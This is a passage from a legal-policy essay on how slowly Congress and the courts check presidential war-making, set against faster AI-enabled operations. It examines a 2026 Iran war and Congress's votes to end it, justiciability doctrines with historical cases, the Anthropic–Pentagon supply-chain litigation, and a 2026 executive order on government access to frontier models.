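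His administration did have time to win a vote in the Security Council, which approved the use of force on March 17 by 10 to 0 with five abstentions. Clinton had also won the Council's approval to invade Haiti, on July 31, 1994, seven weeks before American troops landed. In the meantime the Senate voted 100 to 0 that the Council's approval was no substitute for its own. Clinton replied that he would welcome Congress's support but did not have to obtain it.

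For some operations, secrecy is a better excuse than speed for acting without Congress. When Jimmy Carter tried to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, his administration said that it could not consult Congress because the mission depended on complete surprise. Carter had outlined a rescue plan to the Senate majority leader shortly beforehand, but without saying that the operation had begun. A president can confide in a few leaders, but a public vote would reveal a secret raid even if Congress could hold it within an hour.

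Members of Congress also had reasons to avoid a decision. A member who votes for a war, for example, shares the blame if it fails. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable The War Powers Resolution* includes the view that Congress has "time and again" let the executive dilute or ignore the law. Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* similarly describes Congress as preferring to leave hard security decisions to the president.

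This record suggests that machine speed is not the main cause of Congress's weakness, since Congress usually fell behind when decisions were made at human speed. But presidents have also used the need for speed to justify acting without Congress. The 2011 opinion on Libya cited the executive's advantage "in situations calling for immediate action", even though that crisis had been building for a month. If military AI made urgent situations more common, presidents could claim urgency more convincingly, and they might also claim it when they had time to wait.

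### Influence without a vote

Waxman doubts that the existing system is as dangerous as its critics believe. He accepts that the War Powers Resolution has not bound presidents as its drafters expected, but he thinks critics pay too much attention to the moment a war starts and to formal votes. Congress also shapes wars by funding forces and holding hearings, and its members can turn the public against a president.

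In the Lebanon mission, one of his examples, opposition in Congress pushed Reagan to move some forces offshore and accept an 18-month limit. A truck bomb killed 241 American service members in October 1983, and Reagan announced the following February that he would redeploy the Marines. In Somalia, Congress pressed Clinton to set a date for withdrawal after American casualties rose in 1993. In 1983 the House rejected a binding limit of 55 American military advisers in El Salvador, but the Reagan administration kept the number at 55 anyway.

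Presidents may also hold back because they expect trouble from Congress. Waxman cites political science studies that find Congress affects how often presidents use force and how much they use, especially when the other party controls it. The list of cases above leaves out wars that presidents decided against, so it may make Congress look weaker than it is, though it is hard to know how many wars Congress has prevented.

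Waxman also doubts that requiring a vote would produce wiser decisions. Congress authorized the wars in Vietnam and, in 2002, Iraq, and he considers both blunders based on faulty assumptions. He adds that a formal vote might even encourage a president to take greater risks, because Congress would share the blame. He made these arguments in 2024, two years before Trump began a large air war against Iran without authorization.

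Ingber replies that the start of a conflict is the most critical moment, because Congress can't realistically refuse to support troops who are already in danger. She applies this even to small uses of force and troop movements, since they can lead to a war that nobody voted for. She thinks better statutes alone would not be enough, because the executive's lawyers would interpret them as they have interpreted the War Powers Resolution. She also warns that presidents have delegated much of the power to use force to lower-level officials and officers, so some decisions never reach the president.

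Waxman's argument is the stronger one for wars with many troops on the ground. His best examples all involve Americans stationed abroad, and American deaths gave Congress its influence in Lebanon and Somalia. He concedes that drone strikes and cyberattacks are less visible and face less scrutiny, though he adds that journalists and modern communications make secrets harder to keep. An automated cyberattack would involve no visible troops and might kill no Americans, so Congress would have neither a required vote nor much of the public pressure that has sometimes substituted for one.

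## The Iran war of 2026 and Congress's votes to end it

Congress had a better chance to check the war with Iran after it began than it has with most military operations, because the war was large and public, killed Americans, raised fuel prices and went on for months. If votes could not stop this war, they are unlikely to stop one that is faster and less public.

### From the first strikes to the deadline

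The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, without authorization from Congress. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials, and no later vote could undo those deaths.

A few members had some warning of the attack. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that the administration had met once with the eight leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings, phoned them just before the attack, and met once with a larger group of 20. He said his own committee had not held a hearing, and complained that Iran was "just a footnote" in the State of the Union address Trump gave four days before the attack.

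Trump reported the strikes to Congress on March 2, which set the 60-day deadline at May 1. On March 4 the House debated a concurrent resolution to end the war. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the president was using his own constitutional power against an imminent threat, and that Iran had posed this threat for 40 years. Mast meant that earlier presidents had failed to deal with it, but a threat that had lasted 40 years also left Congress plenty of time to vote before the strikes.

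Both chambers narrowly rejected measures to end the war that week, according to Just Security. By Anderson's count, the Senate had voted down seven joint resolutions and the House two concurrent resolutions by mid-May, mostly along party lines.

On April 7 Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The Navy began to blockade Iran's oil exports on April 13, and on April 19 it fired on an Iranian ship, which Marines seized. On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", saying the two sides had not exchanged fire since April 7. He did not claim the 30-day extension. On May 4 the military started Project Freedom, an operation with 15,000 service members to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces attacked it repeatedly, and Trump suspended the operation on May 6.

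Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, finds that the statute still had some effect even in this war. Trump publicly called the 60-day limit unconstitutional, but he claimed in his letter to have met it. Like earlier presidents, he both read the law generously and changed the pace and scope of the fighting.

### How a majority formed

The Senate acted first, voting on May 19 to take a joint resolution against the war out of committee. Anderson attributes the few changed votes to the war's growing unpopularity, Trump's decision to continue it past the 60-day deadline, and primary elections in which challengers backed by Trump had beaten sitting Republicans.

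House Republican leaders postponed a vote on a similar measure the next day, apparently because they expected to lose. They lost the vote on June 3, when four Republicans joined the Democrats. A week later the United States bombed Iran again, after Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, according to Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026).

| Date | Days after first strike | Vote | Result |
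|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | 80 | Senate, to take a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50–47 |
| June 3 | 95 | House, concurrent resolution | Passed, 215–208 |
| June 23 | 115 | Senate, the same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50–48 |
| July 23 | 145 | House, second concurrent resolution | Passed, 214–208 |
| July 23 | 145 | Senate, similar measure | Failed, 47–49 |
| September 24 | 208 | Senate, measure the House had passed | Failed, 49–50 |

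With the Senate's vote on June 23, both chambers had agreed for the first time to end this war. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called it the first time since 1973 that both had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. That is true only of concurrent resolutions, because both chambers had also passed two joint resolutions to do so in Trump's first term, which he vetoed.

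Two absences helped decide the result. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted yes and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted no. Two other Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, were absent. McConnell had recently been in the hospital, and McCormick was traveling with Trump. If both had voted no, the Senate would have split 50 to 50 and the measure would have failed.

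### What followed

The Senate voted during a lull in the fighting. Under an interim agreement, the United States had lifted its blockade and some oil sanctions, and the two governments had up to 60 days to negotiate a final deal. On July 10 Trump said talks would continue but the ceasefire was over, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026). Within another week he had restored the blockade and resumed the bombing.

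The House passed its second resolution on July 23. The White House responded that such measures lacked the force of law and that the president needed "the ability to act decisively" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). By then, 18 American service members had been killed, up from 13 at the time of the June vote.

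The Senate no longer had a majority for ending the war. Common Dreams reports that Susan Collins was the only Republican senator to vote against the war that day. Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski, who had voted yes in June, were absent. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who had voted yes after losing his primary, now voted no.

In September the Senate came within a vote of passing another measure. Paul, Murkowski, Collins and, for the first time, Thom Tillis supported it, while one Democrat was absent. Her vote would have produced a tie, which Vice President JD Vance could have broken against the measure, as he had done earlier in the year on Venezuela. In the House, seven Republicans had backed the September measure, three more than in June. DeCamp (2026) points out in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that the later defeats did not repeal the June resolution.

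In November the House also rejected an attempt to impeach Hegseth on grounds that included waging the war without Congress's approval. According to Lucas (2026), in *US War on Iran, Day 259*, the United States carried out what it called "minor" strikes on an island in the Strait of Hormuz that month, and Vance reportedly took over the contacts with Tehran.

The war had not ended by December 7. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American blockade and continuing strikes by both sides, though less intense than in the first weeks. Iran still claimed control of the strait.

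### Had the hostilities ended?

The administration's case rests on a definition of "hostilities" that the executive branch has used since 1975. The State Department's legal adviser told Congress that year that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Under that definition, a ceasefire can end hostilities, and later shooting can count as new hostilities with their own 60-day period. Earlier administrations had also practiced this "salami slicing." Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the February campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American forces would shoot only if shot at first.

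Critics reject the definition. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues that the House committee's broader reading from 1973 is better evidence of what Congress meant than an administration's letter from two years later. A blockade also has its own legal meaning, since the Supreme Court in the *Prize Cases* treated Lincoln's proclamation of one as conclusive evidence that a state of war existed.

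The critics add that the administration's argument fails even by its own definition. The Navy had fired on an Iranian ship in April, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said on May 5 that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Trump told a Florida audience "We're in a war" on the day he sent the letter.

Anderson also points out that when earlier administrations divided a conflict into separate incidents, they usually filed a new report for each one. By May 8, the Trump administration had not publicly filed any for the blockade, the seized ship or Project Freedom, although its theory seemed to require them.

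The critics have the better argument about May 1, because the United States was enforcing a blockade and threatening to resume the bombing. Their argument would have been much harder to make if there had been a complete ceasefire and the fleet had been on its way home.

According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), the administration seemed to use the theory differently in July, treating the renewed bombing as a new war with a new clock. If it was a new war, the bombing had resumed by July 17, so the new deadline would have fallen no later than September 17, allowing two days for the report. American strikes continued well after that date, so the administration would need another pause and restart to stay within the law.

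Trump could avoid all this by relying on his other claim, that the limit is unconstitutional. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 1980 that Congress may generally impose a 60-day limit.

### A resolution without the force of law

Meeks, who sponsored the June resolution, calls it binding. It ordered Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or a partner from imminent attack. The administration denies that the resolution has the force of law, and most lawyers expect a court to agree with the administration because of *Chadha*.

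Anderson argues that the resolution can matter legally even if the administration is right about that. A vote by both houses to end a war undercuts the executive branch's claim that Congress has accepted such wars by staying silent. Government lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions supporting a use of force as evidence, so they would have trouble explaining why a resolution opposing one isn't evidence too.

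The other legal effect comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 Supreme Court case that rejected Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson did not say that Congress must express its will in a statute. Just Security concludes that the June resolution puts Trump in the weakest category, and adds that he already had little independent power because he was not repelling a sudden attack.

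The administration would dispute that last step. It claims that Iran's nuclear program gives the president power under Article II to act in self-defense, and Jackson's categories don't define the extent of that power. Its lawyers could also cite the Senate's July and September votes to argue that Congress had not been consistent.

So far the resolution has affected the arguments about the war more than the war itself. For that to change, someone with authority over the president would have to act on the resolution, and Meeks said in July that he wanted the House to sue.

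### What a Democratic Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, after a campaign in which the war had hurt the Republicans. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, explains why this victory gives them no direct way to end the war. They will have comfortable majorities, but too few senators to end a filibuster by themselves and nowhere near two-thirds of either house, so Anderson expects Trump to be able to block any freestanding bill against the war with a veto throughout the next two years. Democrats will have to wait for bills that Trump needs badly enough to accept limits on the war in them, and even then they will probably need some Republican votes.

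Under the Senate's fast-track rules, senators cannot filibuster a resolution ordering troops to withdraw, but those rules do not cover a ban on funding the war. Such a ban is ordinary legislation, so it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate as well as Trump's signature.

Three bills could supply the leverage Anderson describes. The Jerusalem Post's *Can a new Congress end the United States' war with Iran?*, a Reuters explainer from November, discusses each of them:

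- **Government funding.** The current law expires on December 11, and if Congress passes nothing, much of the government shuts down. Once Democrats control Congress, they can include a ban on spending for the war. Trump could veto the bill only by risking a shutdown in which the troops themselves might go unpaid.
- **The annual defense policy bill.** Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and it could refuse to authorize money for the war in the next one. Senators opposed to the war had already blocked a floor vote on the bill in July.
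- **The request for war money.** Trump has asked for an additional $67 billion for the war.

Congress's best opportunity may be the administration's request for new appropriations. Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* argues that the administration can't fight indefinitely without them. The president needs a majority to approve the money, so Congress can deny it by not acting. Congress could also grant the money for a fixed period, as it did for the mission in Somalia.

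Funding the war also carries a legal risk, because a president may cite the funding as approval of the war, as Clinton's lawyers did over Kosovo. Katherine Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says in Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump's Iran War* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether spending bills can serve as authorization for a war. If Congress paid for a few more months in order to end the war, the bill would need to state that it did not authorize the war.

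Sledge (2026) reports in *Dems Have an Opportunity to Force an End to the Iran War* that opponents of the war urged Democrats in October to use this power in the final weeks of the current Congress, even at the risk of a shutdown. Republicans control both chambers until January, and Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said his party would not send Trump a bill he was going to veto. The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, 309 days after the first strike.

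### Where the 115 days went

Congress needed 115 days to deliver its first joint rebuke. The dates of the debates and votes give a rough division of that time.

| Period | Days | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| First strike to first House debate, March 4 | 4 | Procedure |
| March 4 to the first Senate majority, May 19 | 76 | Party loyalty |
| May 19 to the House vote, June 3 | 15 | Republican leaders' control of the House schedule |
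| June 3 to the Senate vote, June 23 | 20 | Procedure |

Procedure accounts for 24 days, about a fifth of the total. The Senate took 20 days, close to the 18 that the War Powers Resolution allows for a measure from the other chamber. House leaders used procedure to add another two weeks, but they did so to protect a president of their own party.

Party loyalty explains most of the remaining time. Congress voted in the first week, but opponents of the war lacked a majority. Some Republicans no doubt believed in the war, and votes don't show whether members acted from conviction or fear. But Trump gave Republicans reason to fear opposing the war. After the House vote in June, he called the four Republicans who had broken with their party "GRANDSTANDERS!" and said they should be ashamed.

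The veto did not directly cause any of the 115 days, because a concurrent resolution never goes to the president. It explains much more of what happened afterward, when Congress could pass either a measure that Trump would ignore or one that he would veto. By December 7 the war had continued for another 167 days.

This delay did not depend on machine speed. People ordered the attack, the blockade and the return to bombing, and they had days or weeks to consider the later decisions. Even if Congress could have voted within an hour, it would still have lacked a majority in March and two-thirds in June.

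Speed did increase the damage done while Congress waited. With help from AI targeting, American forces hit thousands of targets before the April ceasefire. The Senate did not have a majority against the war until weeks later. A slower campaign would have hit fewer targets by the ceasefire, but Congress would still have had no part in the decision to stop.

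## Why courts usually rule late, and when a late ruling still works

One federal judge can order the government to stop an unlawful action without a majority in Congress or the president's signature, sometimes within hours of a request. The party loyalty that for months kept Congress from voting against the Iran war should not delay a lawsuit. But no court order has ever ended an American war, mainly because of the rules judges use to decide which cases to hear.

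### Who may sue, and when

Standing is the rule that a plaintiff must have a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that a court could remedy. Someone who merely objects to a war doesn't have standing, and individual members of Congress usually don't either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members said a new law had weakened their votes, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because any loss fell on Congress as a whole.

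Under the ripeness doctrine, courts decline to decide suits that come too early. In November 1990, 54 members of Congress sued to stop George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without a vote. In *Dellums v. Bush*, Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's claim that only the president could decide whether an attack would be a war. But he refused to issue an order, because Congress as a whole had not taken a position and Bush had not clearly committed himself to attack. The bombing began five weeks after Greene ruled, and Congress authorized the war in the meantime.

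Mootness ends a suit when a court has nothing left to decide. The air war over Kosovo shows how quickly that can happen. Tom Campbell, a California Republican, and other House members sued Bill Clinton on April 30, 1999, two days after the House's tied vote.

| Event | Days after the first strike |
|---|---|
| Campbell and others sue | 37 |
| Trial judge dismisses the case for lack of standing | 76 |
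| NATO suspends the bombing | 78 |
| Appeals court upholds the dismissal | 331 |

In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the members of Congress lacked standing because Congress had its own ways to stop a war, such as passing a law or refusing to fund it. One of the three judges, Raymond Randolph, added that the case was moot. No judge decided whether Clinton had broken the law.

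The court's reasoning on standing is weaker than it seems, because the president's veto makes it very hard for Congress to pass a law stopping a war.

A long war can also outlast the plaintiff's case. Nathan Smith, an Army captain deployed to Kuwait, sued Barack Obama in 2016 over the campaign against the Islamic State, which was then almost two years old. The trial judge dismissed the suit, although a soldier under orders seems a better plaintiff than a legislator. Smith had left active duty by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2018, so the court declared his case moot even though the campaign continued.

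### Judges can move quickly

Slow procedure is only a small part of why courts usually rule late. In 1973 Elizabeth Holtzman, a congresswoman from Brooklyn, and several Air Force officers challenged the bombing of Cambodia. A trial judge ruled for them on July 25 and ordered the bombing to stop, but an appeals court suspended his order. On August 4 Justice William Douglas put the order back into force. Justice Thurgood Marshall consulted the other members of the Supreme Court and suspended it again the same day. Four days later the appeals court threw out the case, and the bombing continued until August 15, the date Congress had set for ending its funding.

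The justices decided in less than a day to let American planes keep bombing another country.

Two immigration cases from 2025 show what judges can do when they are willing to intervene quickly. On March 15 the Trump administration began flying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Lawyers had sued early that morning, and by evening Judge James Boasberg had ordered the planes to turn back. Two were already in the air and flew on. The administration argued that his order did not cover planes outside American airspace. More than 130 men then spent four months in the prison.

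In April, lawyers warned that the government was about to remove more Venezuelans, this time from Texas. The Supreme Court blocked the removals at about one in the morning on April 19, while the men were still in the country. The courts acted within a day both times, but only the second order came in time to stop the removals.

Courts can therefore shorten their procedures enough to rule before an action is finished if it takes a day or more and someone learns of it and sues at once, but they can't do this for an action that takes three minutes.

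### Questions that judges leave to the president

Under the political question doctrine, judges refuse to decide matters that they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which they have no legal standard to apply. In 1998, a U.S. missile strike destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to al-Qaeda and chemical weapons. The owners denied any such link and sued. In 2010, the full D.C. Circuit held in *El-Shifa v. United States* that courts could not review the decision to attack. The owners had a concrete injury and wanted a remedy that a court can grant after the fact, but no judge decided whether the government was right about the factory.

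Suing before an attack may not help either. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen, asked a court to stop the government from killing his son. The ACLU and CCR, which represented the father, said in *Obama Administration Claims Unchecked Authority to Kill Americans Outside Combat Zones* (2010) that government lawyers had claimed "unreviewable authority" over such killings. The judge dismissed the suit that December, finding that the father lacked standing and that most of the case was a political question. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki almost ten months later. His family then sued for damages, and in 2014 a different judge ruled that the law gave them no remedy.

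Courts were once more willing to award damages for unlawful acts of war. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a navy captain had to pay the owner of a ship he had seized outside the limits of a statute. Damages are a useful check on fast operations because they don't require a court to stop the operation. Ruhl describes the later history of war powers as one of "judicial retreat".

Secrecy creates further obstacles. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that can't proceed without it. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The government declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance problems with the aircraft and contained little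 about the secret equipment on board.

The other obstacle is that people can't easily show an injury from a program they know nothing about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring a telephone company to hand over its customers' call records. The order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, one of those customers, proof of its own injury, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records program was unlawful.

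Both obstacles would be greater for a military AI system inside Deeks's double black box, because an injured person might not know that software was involved.

Even when a case gets past these barriers, judges tend to accept the executive's assessment of a security threat. This habit, called deference, makes a ruling for the government more likely.

### The suit against the Iran war

On September 24, 2026, the Senate rejected another measure against the Iran war by one vote. The same day, NIAC Action, an Iranian American group that favors diplomacy, sued the administration in federal court in Washington. The group wants a judge to declare that the war violates the constitutional clause giving Congress the power to declare war, according to Hurowitz (2026) in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*.

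The case was still pending on December 4, when Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) reported that NIAC and eight Iranians who had lost relatives in the war were asking the court to rule that Trump had violated the Constitution.

In some ways this suit is stronger than Campbell's. The relatives have suffered a far more concrete injury than a legislator whose vote had no effect, and the war has not ended. The concurrent resolution of June 2026 also helps with ripeness, because Greene wanted Congress as a whole to take a position, and both houses have voted to end the war.

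The case still faces serious difficulties. A declaration would not undo the deaths, so the plaintiffs may have to show that the war continues to threaten them. The government can argue that foreign citizens abroad generally have no constitutional rights, and the plaintiffs can reply that their claim concerns who may start a war, whoever the victims are. A judge could also treat the dispute as a political question, or cite the Senate's later votes as evidence that Congress has no settled position. The suit will probably fail unless the judges depart from the approach they took in *Campbell*.

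Members of Congress have considered suing too. In July, John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would challenge the war in court (Office of Rep. John Larson, *‘We Must Cut Off Funding’*, 2026). *Raines* and *Campbell* would make it hard for him to win on his own.

The House has a better chance if it sues as a body, as Gregory Meeks proposed. Common Dreams reported that a large coalition of civil liberties, veterans' and antiwar groups also urged Congress to sue. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House challenge Trump's spending on a border wall that Congress had declined to fund. But that precedent is weak, because the Supreme Court vacated the ruling a year later, after a new president had stopped the construction. The House can authorize a suit without the Senate or the president, so the new Democratic majority could do it in January.

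### Late rulings that still worked

Courts have ruled against presidents in several major disputes about national security or emergency powers. The rulings took from about two weeks to more than six years.

| Case | What the executive did | Ruling | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. United States* | Sued to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, June 15, 1971 | June 30, 1971 | 15 |
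| *Youngstown* | Ordered the seizure of steel mills, April 8, 1952 | June 2, 1952 | 55 |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* | Ordered the first tariffs under emergency powers, February 1, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | 384 |
| *Rasul v. Bush* | Brought the first prisoners to Guantánamo Bay, January 11, 2002 | June 28, 2004 | 899 |
| *Boumediene v. Bush* | The same | June 12, 2008 | 2,344 |

The Pentagon Papers case was the fastest because the executive could not act alone. Richard Nixon needed a court order to stop newspapers from printing the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, so the courts could check him before he acted. Judges temporarily barred publication while they considered the case, which gave the Supreme Court a strong reason to hurry. The Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. In dissent, Justice John Harlan called its pace "almost irresponsibly feverish".

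In *Youngstown*, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills before the courts ruled, to prevent a strike that he said would endanger troops in Korea. A trial judge ruled against him after 21 days and the Supreme Court after 55, while the war was still going on. Truman could return the mills on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling because the companies' managers had kept running them in the government's name.

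The prisoners held after the September 11 attacks waited much longer. In *Rasul* the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges could hear challenges from foreigners held at Guantánamo. On the same day, in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, it ruled that an American citizen held as an enemy fighter must have a fair chance to dispute the government's claims. About three months later, the government sent Yaser Hamdi to Saudi Arabia instead of giving him a hearing.

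Congress then tried to remove the Guantánamo cases from the courts. The Supreme Court restored them in 2008, when it held in *Boumediene* that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Five months later a trial judge ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene and four others for lack of evidence, and Boumediene left for France in May 2009. He had been detained for more than seven years. The ruling could still help him only because detention is ongoing, so a judge can end it even after a long delay.

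### The tariffs and the refunds

The tariff case shows how much a late ruling can repair when the harm is financial. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on emergencies that originate abroad. The Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, ruled against the main tariffs on May 28, 2025, 56 days after he announced the broadest of them. An appeals court let the government keep collecting during the appeal, and collection continued for almost nine months before the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law does not authorize tariffs.

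The majority did not say what should happen to the money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that refunds were likely to be a "mess". In March 2026 a trade court judge ordered refunds for importers generally, including those that had not sued. Customs officials estimated that more than 330,000 importers were owed a total of about $166 billion.

A tariff refund goes to whoever paid the government, who is often not the person who bore the cost. Lee and Schonfeld, in *The Gavel*, report that FedEx sued the government for refunds while its customers sued FedEx to recover what they had paid. A shopper who paid a higher price in a store has little hope of getting the money back, and no refund will reopen a business that the tariffs forced to close.

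The ruling also left Trump other ways to tax imports. On the day he lost, he announced a new global tariff under a different statute. A court can undo one use of power without preventing a similar one, although the new tariff could last only 150 days unless Congress extended it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military AI reached the courts in 2026, and judges decided it without invoking the barriers that stop most war powers cases. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

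*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. On February 24, Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

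Hegseth relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases. The table combines the California case with the Washington case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks.

| Date in 2026 | Days after Trump's order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 4 | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply chain risk |
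| March 9 | 10 | Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | 27 | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| April 8 | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation but speeds up the case |
| August 27 | 181 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | 210 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government, 2 to 1 |
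| October 13 | 228 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin accepted that judges owe deference on national security, but she concluded that the evidence contradicted the claimed fear of sabotage. For example, the department had kept negotiating a contract after it announced the ban.

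The D.C. Circuit (2026) gave deference much more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The day before the ruling, Trump had ordered the ceasefire in the war with Iran, which Congress had never authorized. A president who starts a war on his own authority may therefore gain more deference in other cases.

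In September the two courts' disagreement became one over what "supply chain risk" means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered a company's actions and not its motives. On that reading, a supplier that openly insists on contractual limits can count as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the law to stop deceptive acts by hostile parties. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

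Both rulings stood after the D.C. Circuit's decision because they concern different statutes. Anthropic had won against the wider ban but remained excluded from military supply chains under the other law. Its request for a rehearing was still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

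Anthropic could get a ruling within a month because it was losing business, the ban was still in force, and a judge could lift it. But winning in court would not necessarily restore its position. The March order (Lin, 2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The longer the litigation lasts, the more military systems will depend on a competitor's model.

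### AI-driven actions that a ruling could not reach

The successful cases had a plaintiff with a concrete injury, an ongoing action, and effects that a court could at least partly reverse. The steel companies wanted their mills back, the prisoners wanted to be released, the importers wanted their money back, and Chadha wanted to avoid deportation. These conditions don't guarantee a victory, as Anthropic's loss in Washington shows, but without them a late ruling can do little to stop or undo the action itself.

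The automated counterattack in Rozenshtein's scenario would lack all three. The injured party is a foreign military, which is very unlikely to get a hearing in an American court. The operation lasts about three minutes, and no judge can restore the air defenses or calm a government preparing to retaliate. If the malware also cut off a hospital's electricity, the patients' families would have a concrete injury, but they would face the same doctrine as the owners of the Sudanese factory.

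If an automated attack damaged an American company's servers, by contrast, the company could sue for its losses, but it would first have to discover that its own government was responsible. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which might leave the company unable to prove what the software had done.

Judges make an exception to mootness for actions that are too short to litigate but likely to happen again. A series of three-minute cyberattacks seems to qualify, but the same plaintiff must normally expect to suffer the same harm again. The Supreme Court applied a similar requirement strictly in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police had choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. He could sue for damages, but he could not get an order against future chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. A company hit by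 accident in one automated attack would have the same problem.

Courts have much more power over AI systems that keep affecting identifiable people inside the United States. If software froze thousands of bank accounts in a second, the owners would know by the next morning, and a judge could order the bank to release the money. Courts would have more difficulty with the surveillance that continues after the emergency in Rozenshtein's other scenario. A judge could still stop it months or years later, but someone would first need proof that the system had watched them. In the phone-records case, that proof came from a leak.

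## Executive decisions about frontier AI made in days or weeks

A statute usually takes months to pass, so the executive can consider a decision for a week, carry it out in an afternoon and still finish long before Congress votes. A president can therefore outpace Congress without acting in milliseconds, and several decisions that officials made about frontier AI in 2026 fit this slower version of the argument.

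### The June order and the June letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such advanced hacking abilities that the White House began work on an order about early government access to the most capable models. The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it in May but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to the legal news site Lawfare, the cancellation reportedly followed phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump signed a revised version of the order 12 days later, on June 2, with 30 days of early access instead of 90.

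Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they may help choose. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

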